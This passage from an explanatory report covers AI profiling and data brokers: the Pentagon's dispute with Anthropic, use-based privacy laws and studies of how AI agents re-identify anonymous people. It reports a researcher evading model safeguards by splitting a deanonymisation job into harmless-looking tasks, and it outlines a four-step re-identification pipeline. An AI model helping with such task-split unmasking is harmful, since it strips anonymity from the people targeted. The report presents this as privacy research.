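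The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic that described how much data the department and other agencies already collect, and the danger of applying AI to it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Thayer's distinction between refusing business and holding a veto also partly supports Anthropic's position. The company offered its product on limited terms, and the Pentagon was free to buy from somebody else. Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic went beyond choosing another supplier. But the Pentagon had by then built Claude into its systems, and its lawyers argued in May that Anthropic might cut off access at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

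Another weakness of leaving limits to developers, regardless of who was right, is that a company can drop rules it adopted voluntarily. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions under heavy pressure, but it had chosen to relax others for national security customers.

### The eight replacement deals

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". According to Just Security, most of these companies have accepted the Pentagon's view that existing law is enough.

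OpenAI has gone further than that on paper. It says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 it amended the contract after critics called the original wording too loose. The new language, as chief executive Sam Altman published it, bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including tracking them with commercially acquired personal data. That covers the purchases the Pentagon otherwise leaves out of its definition of surveillance. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for searches that pick up Americans while looking for someone else.

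OpenAI also says in its statements about the contract that it supplies its models only through the cloud, so they run on central servers and not on equipment in the field. This lets the company keep its filters in place. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could detect a breach of the contract, because much of the relevant work would be classified.

The Pentagon's move to other models took a little over six months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified work had left Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the military's main AI targeting and intelligence system, which runs on Palantir's software, had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying it was a mistake to depend on a single model. He said Maven users preferred newer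 versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. Michael was defending his department's decision, so his account of how happily people switched deserves some caution.

Switching away from Claude was not easy either. The Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, even as the department barred other contractors from using it. In May, while government lawyers were defending the blacklisting in court, officials were working out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats. A developer has some bargaining power while its model can do something other models cannot.

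That power tends not to last, and a buyer with several suppliers needs only one that will accept its terms. Michael's stated aim of keeping several models on hand weakens every developer's position, whatever its reasons. Resistance is also expensive. Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, a figure that other developers will have noticed. The dispute shows that one company cannot impose a limit on a government, but OpenAI's contract contains a version of Anthropic's limit, and public attention to the dispute may have helped to put it there.

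### Profiling that safeguards do not reach

The Pentagon had to negotiate for its replacements, but a smaller buyer can download an open-weight model. DeepSeek V3, which refused none of Chen and colleagues' requests, is open-weight. So is Qwen3 Coder, which refused nearly all the requests when it had no web search, so a downloaded model can keep some protection from its training. But its developer cannot monitor the user, update the filters or close an account, and a licence that forbids surveillance does little if nobody can find the people who break it.

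Much profiling also happens without a language model. Long before chatbots, intelligence agencies combined location, communications and financial records in Palantir's Gotham platform to reconstruct people's daily routines and contacts. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link people and organisations across government and commercial databases. Such software matches records by shared identifiers, and chatbot safeguards do not affect it. Safeguards can limit only what language models add, such as answers to open-ended questions about who in a dataset is likely to attend a protest.

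The formula for model-level safeguards shows how these gaps combine. Suppose that 70 per cent of harmful AI profiling runs on models with safeguards, that these models decline 40 per cent of the requests, as ChatGPT did in Hussain's test, and that half of the people turned away go to another model. The safeguards then cut harmful profiling by 14 per cent (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5). If developers improved the safeguards so that the models declined 95 per cent of requests, the reduction would rise to 33 per cent. But if nine in ten of the people turned away found another model, it would be only about 7 per cent, even with the improved safeguards. Apart from the 40 per cent, these numbers are invented, and the 40 per cent comes from a set of requests that was not meant to be representative. Still, the result depends heavily on how many people switch to another model, which is the factor developers control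 least.

Determined buyers such as the Pentagon will often switch to another model if one refuses. But a single refusal may be enough to stop a jealous former partner or an employee acting on passing curiosity. Safeguards probably do the most to stop people like these, who have little money or skill and little commitment to the task.

Requests that look innocent are a problem even for the best-protected model. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, the user suspects a customer of posting anonymous reviews to raise a product's ratings, and asks the model to find that customer among the reviewers. A shop might ask this to catch fraud, but a company that wanted to punish a critic could send nearly the same request with the same data. A model that refused one request would probably have to refuse the other.

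In Ruth's case, too, the screening company need not mention pregnancy. It can ask whether she is likely to be available throughout the coming year, which is a normal thing for an employer to want to know, and her clinic visits will influence the answer. The harm comes after the model has answered, when the employer turns her down because of that answer.

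## The case for regulating what profiles are used for

An American employer with 15 or more staff breaks the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 if it rejects a job applicant because she is pregnant. The law applies whether the employer learned of the pregnancy from a data broker, a language model or a mutual friend.

Companies that trade in personal data and some scholars who want stronger privacy law both favour use-based rules like this one, but the two groups have rather different rules in mind.

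### Harmless data and harmful uses

CIPL holds that data is neither good nor bad until somebody applies it. A bank can use the same records to lend to someone other lenders overlooked or to refuse people unfairly. CIPL's host law firm and more than 80 member companies fund it, which is a reason to look closely at its account of what brokers contribute.

That account consists mostly of short descriptions of unnamed products. One broker compares digital and physical records to confirm a customer's identity. Others look for unusual typing patterns or check that an applicant for a loan or disaster relief owns the house in question. CIPL gives no figures for the fraud these products prevent or the loans they make possible. Its argument about consent is stronger. A bank cannot sensibly ask permission to run a fraud check, because a person using a stolen identity would refuse.

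A legislature can address that point by exempting fraud checks from a sale ban. CIPL also warns that categorical bans drive harmful practices underground, but it offers no example. It does describe a criminal market that combines stolen records with records from legitimate brokers, which suggests that the legal trade also supplies the illegal one.

CIPL would have brokers justify their activities in written assessments. Fraud prevention would face few restrictions, sensitive data would get closer oversight, and practices with no legitimate purpose would be illegal. CIPL thus accepts some bans. It disagrees with advocates of sale bans largely over who decides which purposes are legitimate, and under its plan the broker makes the first assessment.

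Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University who also founded a company that sells privacy training, starts from the weakness that the inference scholars identified in sale bans. *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) criticises laws that give extra protection to categories such as health or religion. If the law also protects everything that could support a sensitive inference, nearly all personal data becomes sensitive. Solove would base protection on harm and risk instead. A supermarket can harmlessly use Ruth's purchase of folic acid to restock a shelf, but a landlord could harm her by using it to avoid letting to a family. Solove also counts the risks of collecting and transferring data, so his argument does not support leaving the data trade unregulated.

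A use-based law depends on agreement about which uses are harmful. In May 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with corporate funders, held a discussion among companies, advocates and academics. According to Francis, who works there, participants came closest to agreeing about individuals who use broker data to stalk or harass someone. They agreed less about government purchases of that data, and least about whether commercial uses such as targeted advertising cause real harm. Legislators will therefore find it easiest to write use-based rules against conduct that is mostly illegal already.

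### One refused flat

The Fair Credit Reporting Act shows how a use-based law works. Suppose Ruth Hallam applies for a flat. The landlord buys a report from a tenant-screening company and turns her down because it lists an eviction case against another woman with the same name.

The Act applies only if the document is a "consumer report". *What States Can Do to Regulate Data Brokers*, a May 2026 guide from the National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit that works for low-income people, explains the two conditions for this. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, credit standing, credit capacity, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. Someone must also have used it, expected to use it or collected it to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose that the Act lists. The eviction record in Ruth's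 report meets both conditions, so the Act's duties apply.

The first duty limits who may buy the report. The screening company may sell it only for a "permissible purpose", such as a landlord's review of an application that Ruth made herself. Marketing does not qualify, and neither does a former partner's curiosity. The company must require its customers to identify themselves and certify why they want the report.

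Next, the company must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". An error alone does not break the law, but a company that matched Ruth to the eviction by name alone would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable. The credit bureau TransUnion once compared customers' first and last names with a Treasury list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and wrongly flagged thousands of people. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could seek damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, but that the other 6,332 in the case could not because their false alerts had stayed in the company's files. The ruling is close to CIPL's view that harm begins with use.

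The landlord must also give Ruth an "adverse action" notice stating that it refused her at least partly because of a report, which company produced the report, and that she has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute it. The landlord doesn't have to tell her which entry counted against her, so she has to request the report to find the eviction.

Ruth disputes the entry. The company normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything wrong or that it cannot verify. By then somebody else is living in the flat, and the Act does not oblige the landlord to reconsider. The correction will help with her next application. She can also sue the screening company, and if the violation was wilful, a court can award her between $100 and $1,000 without proof of financial loss.

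These duties have not made reports reliable. In a 2012 study for Congress, the FTC found that about one in five consumers had a credit report error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. About one in 20 had errors that could have led to worse loan terms. The Act had been in force for four decades by then, though nobody knows how much worse the files would have been without it.

The Act also does little about accurate information that a landlord ought not to use. If the report had included a correct inference that Ruth was pregnant, she would have had nothing to dispute. The Fair Housing Act forbids most landlords to refuse her because she is pregnant, but she would have to prove that was why they refused. The notice would at least have led her to the file.

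### The federal rule that never took effect

A landlord who buys Ruth's marketing profile from a broker may never send her a notice, because the broker can claim that it sells advertising data, not consumer reports. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, proposed to close this gap. The Act would have covered a broker if a buyer used its data for credit, employment, insurance or another listed purpose, regardless of the buyer's stated purpose.

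The bureau also proposed to treat four kinds of information as consumer reports regardless of why they were sold: credit history, credit scores, debt payments, and income or financial tier. Since marketing is not a permissible purpose, the rule would have stopped brokers from selling income bands to advertisers. For those four kinds of data, the use-based law would have worked much like a ban on sales.

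The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under the Trump administration, saying such a rule was not necessary or appropriate at the time.

States could do some of this themselves. About half have their own credit reporting laws, and roughly a dozen, including New York, New Jersey and Colorado, define a consumer report as broadly as federal law does, or nearly so. The National Consumer Law Center suggests that these states could adopt the CFPB's interpretation through regulations or guidance, and thinks federal law probably would not override them. Other states have much narrower laws, and Ohio's covers only information used for insurance. State attorneys general can also sue brokers that meet the existing definition.

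Brokers that deny the Act covers them give up two protections that consumer reporting agencies have. These agencies are partly immune from claims such as defamation and invasion of privacy, and many state privacy laws exempt them.

### Automated decisions

Newer laws apply to decisions that software makes or influences, including decisions based on data that no broker held. California's regulations on automated decision-making and Colorado's law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*.

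California's rules cover automated systems used to make significant decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business must tell people before it uses such a system and explain how the system works. With some exceptions, it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. One exception covers hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job.

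However, the rules apply only if the software "substantially replaces" human judgment. They don't cover a decision if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. That probably excludes Ruth's rejected job application, since someone at the employer read the model's description before choosing another candidate. Most small landlords and employers are also exempt, because the rules cover only businesses with about $28 million in annual revenue, personal data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

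WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further law on 30 September, barring employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Like the regulations, it does not cover decisions in which a person plays a real part.

Colorado's law covers more decisions. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. It also covers insurance and essential government services, and it applies to businesses of any size. After a refusal, the company must explain in plain language what part the software played, and the person can correct factual errors in the data.

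But Colorado's law does not let people correct opinions, predictions or scores. Ruth could fix a wrong address, but not a wrong guess that she was about to take a year off, even though such inferences are AI's main contribution to the profile. She may still be able to have a person reconsider the decision.

Colorado's law is also weaker than the one it replaced. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but rewrote it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software and that only the attorney general can enforce it.

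The attorney general's office held a hearing on its draft rules on 26 October. It has said it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wants at least a year's delay (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A lawsuit by xAI could also postpone the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). Neither state's rules have governed any decisions yet.

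The European Union has gone further and banned some uses. Since 2 February 2025 its AI Act has forbidden social scoring, in which a system rates people over time by their behaviour or personal traits and the score leads to bad treatment. The ban applies only if the treatment is out of proportion to the behaviour or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The second condition describes much of what brokers make possible, such as a landlord judging an applicant by her supermarket purchases.

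The Act also forbids AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The word "solely" could let a police force or a lender avoid such rules by having an employee approve each result. Europe's top court closed part of that gap in December 2023 under the EU's older data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The German credit agency Schufa argued that it only produced scores and lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. California has no equivalent ruling, so a firm that sells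 scores there can more easily say that its customer made the decision.

### Personalised prices

A company can also use a profile to set the price it shows a customer. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on this practice in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), and three states passed broad laws. Maryland's applies "regardless of whether the seller collected or purchased the personal data". A supermarket that used its own loyalty records to raise a shopper's food prices would break that law even if it had never dealt with a broker.

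| Place | What the rule restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, 2025 law | Companies must disclose that personal data affected a price | In force |
| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to raise food prices | In force since 1 October |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services may not set prices from tracked personal data; others must disclose increases | Starts 1 February 2027 |
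| New Jersey | Nobody may use personal data to vary grocery prices | Starts 1 August 2027 |
| New York State, 2026 bill | Businesses may not use personal data to set individual prices | Governor has until 31 December to act |
| New York City | Companies may not use personal data to vary prices for the same goods or services | Council approved it on 12 November |
| California | Retailers could not have set prices from personal data | Bill missed its final vote |

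New York's bill to ban personalized pricing covers purchase history, browsing, location, income and inferred household size, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The bill would still allow prices that change for everyone with demand. Clark's *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* (2026) reported that in mid-November the state attorney general, Letitia James, was arguing against business groups that wanted a veto. California's bill passed both houses, but legislators ran out of time for the last procedural vote, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

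Opponents say that such laws would end discounts. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called New York's bill "a ban on savings" in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Steptoe's *Limits on Surveillance Pricing* makes the economic argument that a coupon can persuade a customer to buy something she would otherwise have left on the shelf, which benefits both her and the shop. That is true for this customer, but the shop could also use the same records to identify a customer who would pay more and charge her a higher price, which would only hurt her.

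The laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey all allow loyalty schemes and various discounts, which addresses much of the complaint but also leaves a loophole. A shop can raise its ordinary price for everyone and use profiles to choose who gets a discount. New Jersey makes this harder by requiring uniform, published terms. It also forbids the shop to use the data for anything else without consent.

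It is too early to judge the results. In Maryland the attorney general must give a shop 45 days to correct a violation before suing, so no case could have begun before mid-November.

### Finding hidden uses

Ruth's job application shows the main weakness of all these rules, which is that violations are hard to notice. The screening company's description of her was almost certainly a consumer report, so the employer should have obtained her written permission to buy it and sent her a copy before turning her down. It did neither, and Ruth took the rejection for an ordinary one. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in August 2026 stressed that personalised prices are also hard for customers and regulators to recognise.

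Supporters of use-based rules reply that notices and audits can bring such practices to light. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These counts do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only to employers whose tools substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies.

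In 2025 the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement and found that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible ones. Determined auditors can therefore detect many possible violations, but applicants rarely complain when they don't know that a tool was used to assess them. California's new automated-decision rules may have a similar problem, because a business can decide that having a human reviewer exempts it.

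Outsiders can also run tests. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative published an experiment in which 437 volunteers checked grocery prices on the delivery service Instacart. Shoppers buying from the same store at the same time saw different prices for about three-quarters of the products, and the highest price was as much as 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart ended its price tests within weeks. The company said it had varied prices at random without using personal data, and the experiment could not show whether that was true. Usually only someone with access to a company's systems can establish why its prices differ.

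Large penalties can make up for a low chance of detection if courts count each sale as a separate violation. New York's bill would allow fines of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, plus restitution, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). A shop that used profiles to overcharge 10,000 customers by $2 each would gain $20,000. If every sale is a violation, the maximum fines come to almost $200 million, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying them would cancel the gain. If the whole scheme is one violation, the shop would repay $20,000 and pay a fine of at most $5,000, so overcharging would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was at least 80%.

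Legislators can also put part of the duty on the seller. A 2026 amendment to Vermont's broker law requires brokers to carry out due diligence before disclosing personal information, and California requires contracts for the sale of personal data to specify limited purposes. A regulator can then use the broker's records to trace the data to its buyers, instead of waiting for Ruth to find out why she was refused. Neither requirement helps when the company making the decision collected the data itself.

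## How much AI profiling depends on purchased data

Rules on data brokers do not restrict profiling that a company does with data it collected itself. Nobody has measured how common this kind of profiling is across the economy. Investigations of particular industries suggest that companies setting personalised prices rely on their own records, while fraudsters and stalkers mostly have to buy the data.

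### Personalised prices

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing tools or advice to hand over documents. FTC staff (2025) published early findings from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six together had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops and hardware stores.

Staff wrote that some of those clients often appeared to supply their own customer data instead of relying on the company that sold them the tool. The tools also gather data as people shop, using web page code that can record which product name a visitor highlights, how far down she scrolls and whether she leaves without buying what is in her basket. Staff described a hypothetical pharmacy that withholds a discount from its regular customers because it infers that they will buy anyway. The pharmacy would need only its own sales records to do that.

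In the findings, data brokers are one of several outside sources from which a client can import data, along with loyalty schemes, booking systems and review sites. Some tools can merge all of this into one profile and tie it to an email address. But staff did not publish how many clients import data or how much of it comes from brokers.

The findings have other limits. Many of the examples are hypothetical, and some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices. Two FTC commissioners opposed publication, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, called the summaries "far from a comprehensive report". After he became chairman in 2025, the agency stopped taking public comments on the study, and Justin Kloczko of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog concluded that the study was probably over.

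### Insurance scores and immigration enforcement

Car insurers depended much more on bought data in the General Motors case, because they had no other way to see how those cars had been driven. They have other information about drivers, such as their own claims files and state driving records, and many offer discounts to customers who let an app monitor their driving. A ban on selling driving data would remove the scores that drivers knew nothing about, but insurers would keep these other sources.

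Immigration officers already have a lot of their own data, including visa applications, border crossings and arrests. According to Just Security, the Palantir tool FALCON-SA linked government and commercial databases and found connections among people and organisations that officers had not known about. The article gives no figure for how many of those connections needed the commercial records. California's register of brokers doesn't show this either, because brokers report only whether they sold data to the federal government, not which agency bought it.

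A language model could also read social media posts and the reports and transcripts that an agency already holds. Just Security warns that an official who trusts a mistaken inference might deny someone an immigration benefit on security grounds.

### Stalking

Stalkers have no customer databases, so they depend on data they can buy or find for free. People-search sites sell profiles that include home addresses to anyone for a small fee. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that people who killed or tried to kill several American political and legal figures had used profiles from such sites to track them. EPIC says brokers have supplied home addresses to abusers for decades.

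Much of the information in these profiles comes from public records, though, and the site saves its customer from searching county by county. An AI agent that can search the web could do the same, so stalkers may come to depend less on people-search sites. Such an agent could not replace app location data, because no public file contains it. The Colorado group that exposed a priest had to buy the record of his phone's movements.

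### Targeted fraud

Fraudsters want lists of people likely to believe a particular story, and brokers sell lists that would suit them. A Texas firm called Datamasters sold lists of people with conditions that included Alzheimer's disease and drug addiction, according to Mondaq's *CalPrivacy doubles down on data brokers*. California's regulator penalised the firm for failing to register, not for misuse of the lists. According to EPIC, scammers stole millions of dollars from elderly Americans after buying data about them from the broker Epsilon.

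Vekaria, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem*, tested how easily a stranger can buy such data. They studied websites that offer health insurance quotes and sell each visitor's details as a "lead" to insurance agents. They invented 105 customers, each with a phone number and an email address, and filled in the form on a different site for each. The sites shared personal details with 73 other companies. Over the next 60 days the invented customers received 6,819 calls, often starting within seconds of submitting the form, and one received 593.

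The researchers then signed up as buyers on three lead platforms, which sold to them without vetting them. They bought leads on real people and on customers they had invented. The records included health conditions and household income, and some platforms let buyers select people by illness, including HIV/AIDS. Some records also contained health details or body weights that were wrong or made up, which could mislead insurers as well as scammers.

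This experiment shows how open the market is but doesn't measure how often criminals use it. But Vekaria and colleagues cite an FTC case in which a website sold loan applications to buyers it had not checked, who used them in fraudulent debt-collection schemes.

The customer typed these details in herself, so they are first-party data until the quotation site sells them. A law that covers only firms with no direct relationship to the person could miss that first sale and apply only to resellers. At least one such site, Healthcare.com, has registered as a broker in California anyway.

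### Which data feeds which harm

The table sorts data by how whoever did the profiling obtained it, so driving records from General Motors count as bought because insurers paid for scores made from them. "Strong" means the data contributed to the harm in known cases. "Moderate" means the practice is known but nobody has measured how much it matters, and "weak" means the data could be used in this way but no case shows it. A dash marks a link that none of the cases above documents.

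| Harm | Bought | First-party | Public | Government-held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised prices | Weak: brokers are one of several outside sources | Moderate: clients supply their own customer records | — | — |
| Insurance scores | Strong: two brokers scored General Motors drivers | Moderate: claims files and driving apps | — | Moderate: state driving records |
| Immigration enforcement | Moderate: FALCON-SA linked commercial databases | — | Weak: language models can read posts | Moderate: FALCON-SA linked government databases |
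| Stalking and attacks | Strong: attackers used people-search profiles | — | Strong: the lawyer who attacked Judge Salas's family used public information | — |
| Targeted fraud | Strong: Epsilon's buyers; the loan applications | — | — | — |

Regulating data sales could therefore prevent a good deal of fraud but relatively little personalised pricing, even if brokers complied equally in both markets. The effect on stalking is harder to judge, because the same address may be for sale on one site and free on another.

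### How accurate bought data is

A buyer loses less from a ban if the data was poor. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. An audience is a group of web users a broker has given a label, such as "males 25–35", usually by guessing from the sites they visit.

The study used a survey panel whose members had stated their age, sex and interests. It matched the members' cookies, the small files that let companies recognise a browser, to the brokers' labels and counted how often the labels were right. The last column of the table gives the share of ordinary internet users who fit the description, which is the accuracy an advertiser would get by picking people at random.

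| Broker's label | Share of labelled users who fitted it | Share of all users who fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Men | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |

On average, the brokers did worse than chance at identifying men. Part of the reason seems to be that families share devices. Only 37.2 per cent of the users labelled as men were men in households with children, compared with 51.4 per cent in households without. Accuracy ranged from 25.7 to 62.7 per cent across individual brokers.

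Suppose a gym pays $2 to show an advertisement 1,000 times and can pay a broker another $1 to choose the viewers (the prices are invented). Without the broker, 480 of the viewers are interested in fitness, and reaching each one costs 0.42 cents. With the broker, 821 are interested and each costs 0.37 cents, so the data is just worth buying. If the gym wants men aged 25 to 54 instead, the broker's list contains 244 of them and a random list contains 265. Buying the data then raises the cost of reaching each one from 0.75 cents to 1.23 cents.

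Neumann and colleagues concluded that purchased audiences are often not worth their price unless the advertising space is expensive, in which case the data adds relatively little to the total cost. Advertisers did better when they also used software to choose the data and the websites. In a separate test, six advertising platforms ran a campaign aimed at men aged 25 to 54, and 59 per cent of the advertisements reached men in that group. The test could not show how much the brokers' data contributed to that result.

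Errors have different effects in other uses. A fraudster who needs five victims from 1,000 calls can use a list that is mostly wrong. If an employer treats a wrong label as fact, the mistake harms the applicant, and the employer may never learn of it.

These figures are old, since the advertising campaign ran in early 2016, and they describe labels attached to browsers. They are weak evidence about files tied to a name and address, and even weaker evidence about a phone's location, which is measured rather than guessed.

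Later work mostly supports the view that the quality of broker data is uneven, but explains the unevenness differently. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports five field tests covering 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or in richer areas were more likely to have a profile and to have an accurate one, apparently because they spend more time online and own more devices. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so some of the gaps found earlier may have come from which people each broker covered. In slides on this research, Neumann and Tucker suggest that accurate profiling may be a worry mainly for rich people, and inaccurate data a bigger worry for people on low incomes.

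A company's own data can be better than purchased data. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, Neumann and Tucker studied advertising aimed at people who choose their firm's computer systems. Demographic data collected directly from users identified these people more reliably than audiences sold by data brokers did, and so did the subject of the page they were reading.

People who ask brokers for their own files find similar problems. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) reports that four brokers sent the researchers vague inferences, with several age ranges for one person or contradictory interests. Two brokers had wrongly labelled a researcher as Hispanic or Spanish-speaking.

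### What AI can do without bought data

Language models can learn about people from what they write in public. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer traits such as a writer's location, occupation and income from hints in ordinary comments. Since 2025 researchers have also used AI agents to identify the writers.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had an AI agent search the web for publications described in interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals about their use of AI, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts. Li picked the 24 interviews in which a scientist seemed to be describing a published work. The agent found the right publication for six of them, and Li checked each match by hand. Some were dissertations, which have one author and so name the interviewee.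 Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. When Li reported the results, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen and colleagues tried the same interviews with a different agent, which named nine of 33 scientists and was probably wrong about two more. Nobody can be sure of the correct answers for these interviews, so the team also ran a test with known answers. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent then identified 226 of them correctly, or 67 per cent, and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

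A further experiment began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The method has four steps:

1. A model summarises what each account's posts reveal about its owner.
2. The system converts every summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to the LinkedIn profile's.
3. One model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks the choice.
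4. The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system discards any match below a set level.

When Lermen and colleagues set the cutoff for accepting a match high enough that 99 per cent of the remaining matches were right, the method still found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An older technique that compares fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1 per cent. The people tested had once linked their two accounts, so they probably took less care to hide than most anonymous users do. The researchers say their figures may overstate how many people such a method would unmask.

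People are also easier to match when they have written more. When the team matched users across film forums on Reddit, at 90 per cent precision, it found 3.1 per cent of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, best show how much results depend on whom researchers choose to test. They first extended the search to all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

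Wen and Li then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. The best five of the 15 set-ups they tried identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models, so no developer could have blocked their use. The agents' guesses were more reliable when they were confident. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18 to 45 per cent of all guesses were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of confident guesses. Somebody running thousands of searches could therefore discard most of the wrong guesses without checking them.

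The gap between 3.4 and 48 per cent exists partly because everyone in the artificial interviews had a public page for the agent to find, while many of the real interviewees had probably published nothing about their work.

Common protections did not help much. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews whose subjects models had already identified, and removed the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3 per cent of these interviews. A standing instruction to protect privacy worked better and cut accuracy in that part of the study from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search.

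All of these methods work only if the target has left information in public. Ruth Hallam told only her family that she was pregnant, so an agent with web search would find little beyond her job, but a broker's file includes her clinic visits. Where public and purchased data both exist, they can be combined. In the test by Thees and colleagues, the simulated broker data contained a phone's movements but no name, and the agents used the public web to find one.

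### What AI developers buy from brokers

On California's 2026 register, 32 brokers reported selling or sharing consumers' data with a developer of generative AI in the past year. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires brokers to report whether they did this, but not which developer received the data, how much it received or what it wanted the data for.

EPIC's list of brokers that reported dealings with foreign adversaries includes nine that also reported sales to AI developers. Three of them, Brandwatch, Meltwater and Socialgist, collect social media posts, news or forum discussions. Moody's and PitchBook sell information about companies and finance, MaxMind estimates the locations of internet addresses, and Similarweb measures website traffic. These developers may have wanted text and business information more than files on households. However, the nine are a poor sample of the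 32 because they were selected for their foreign dealings, and two of them, Clay Labs and Warmly, told EPIC that their reports of foreign sales were wrong.

A developer might train a model on the data, let a chatbot look facts up in it, or use it to advertise its own products. Stanford HAI says little is known about which of these happens, and no rule requires developers to explain. Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, said in Stanford HAI's *Companies That Buy and Sell Your Data* (2026) that brokers' disclosures are "far from complete", so the figure of 32 may be too low.

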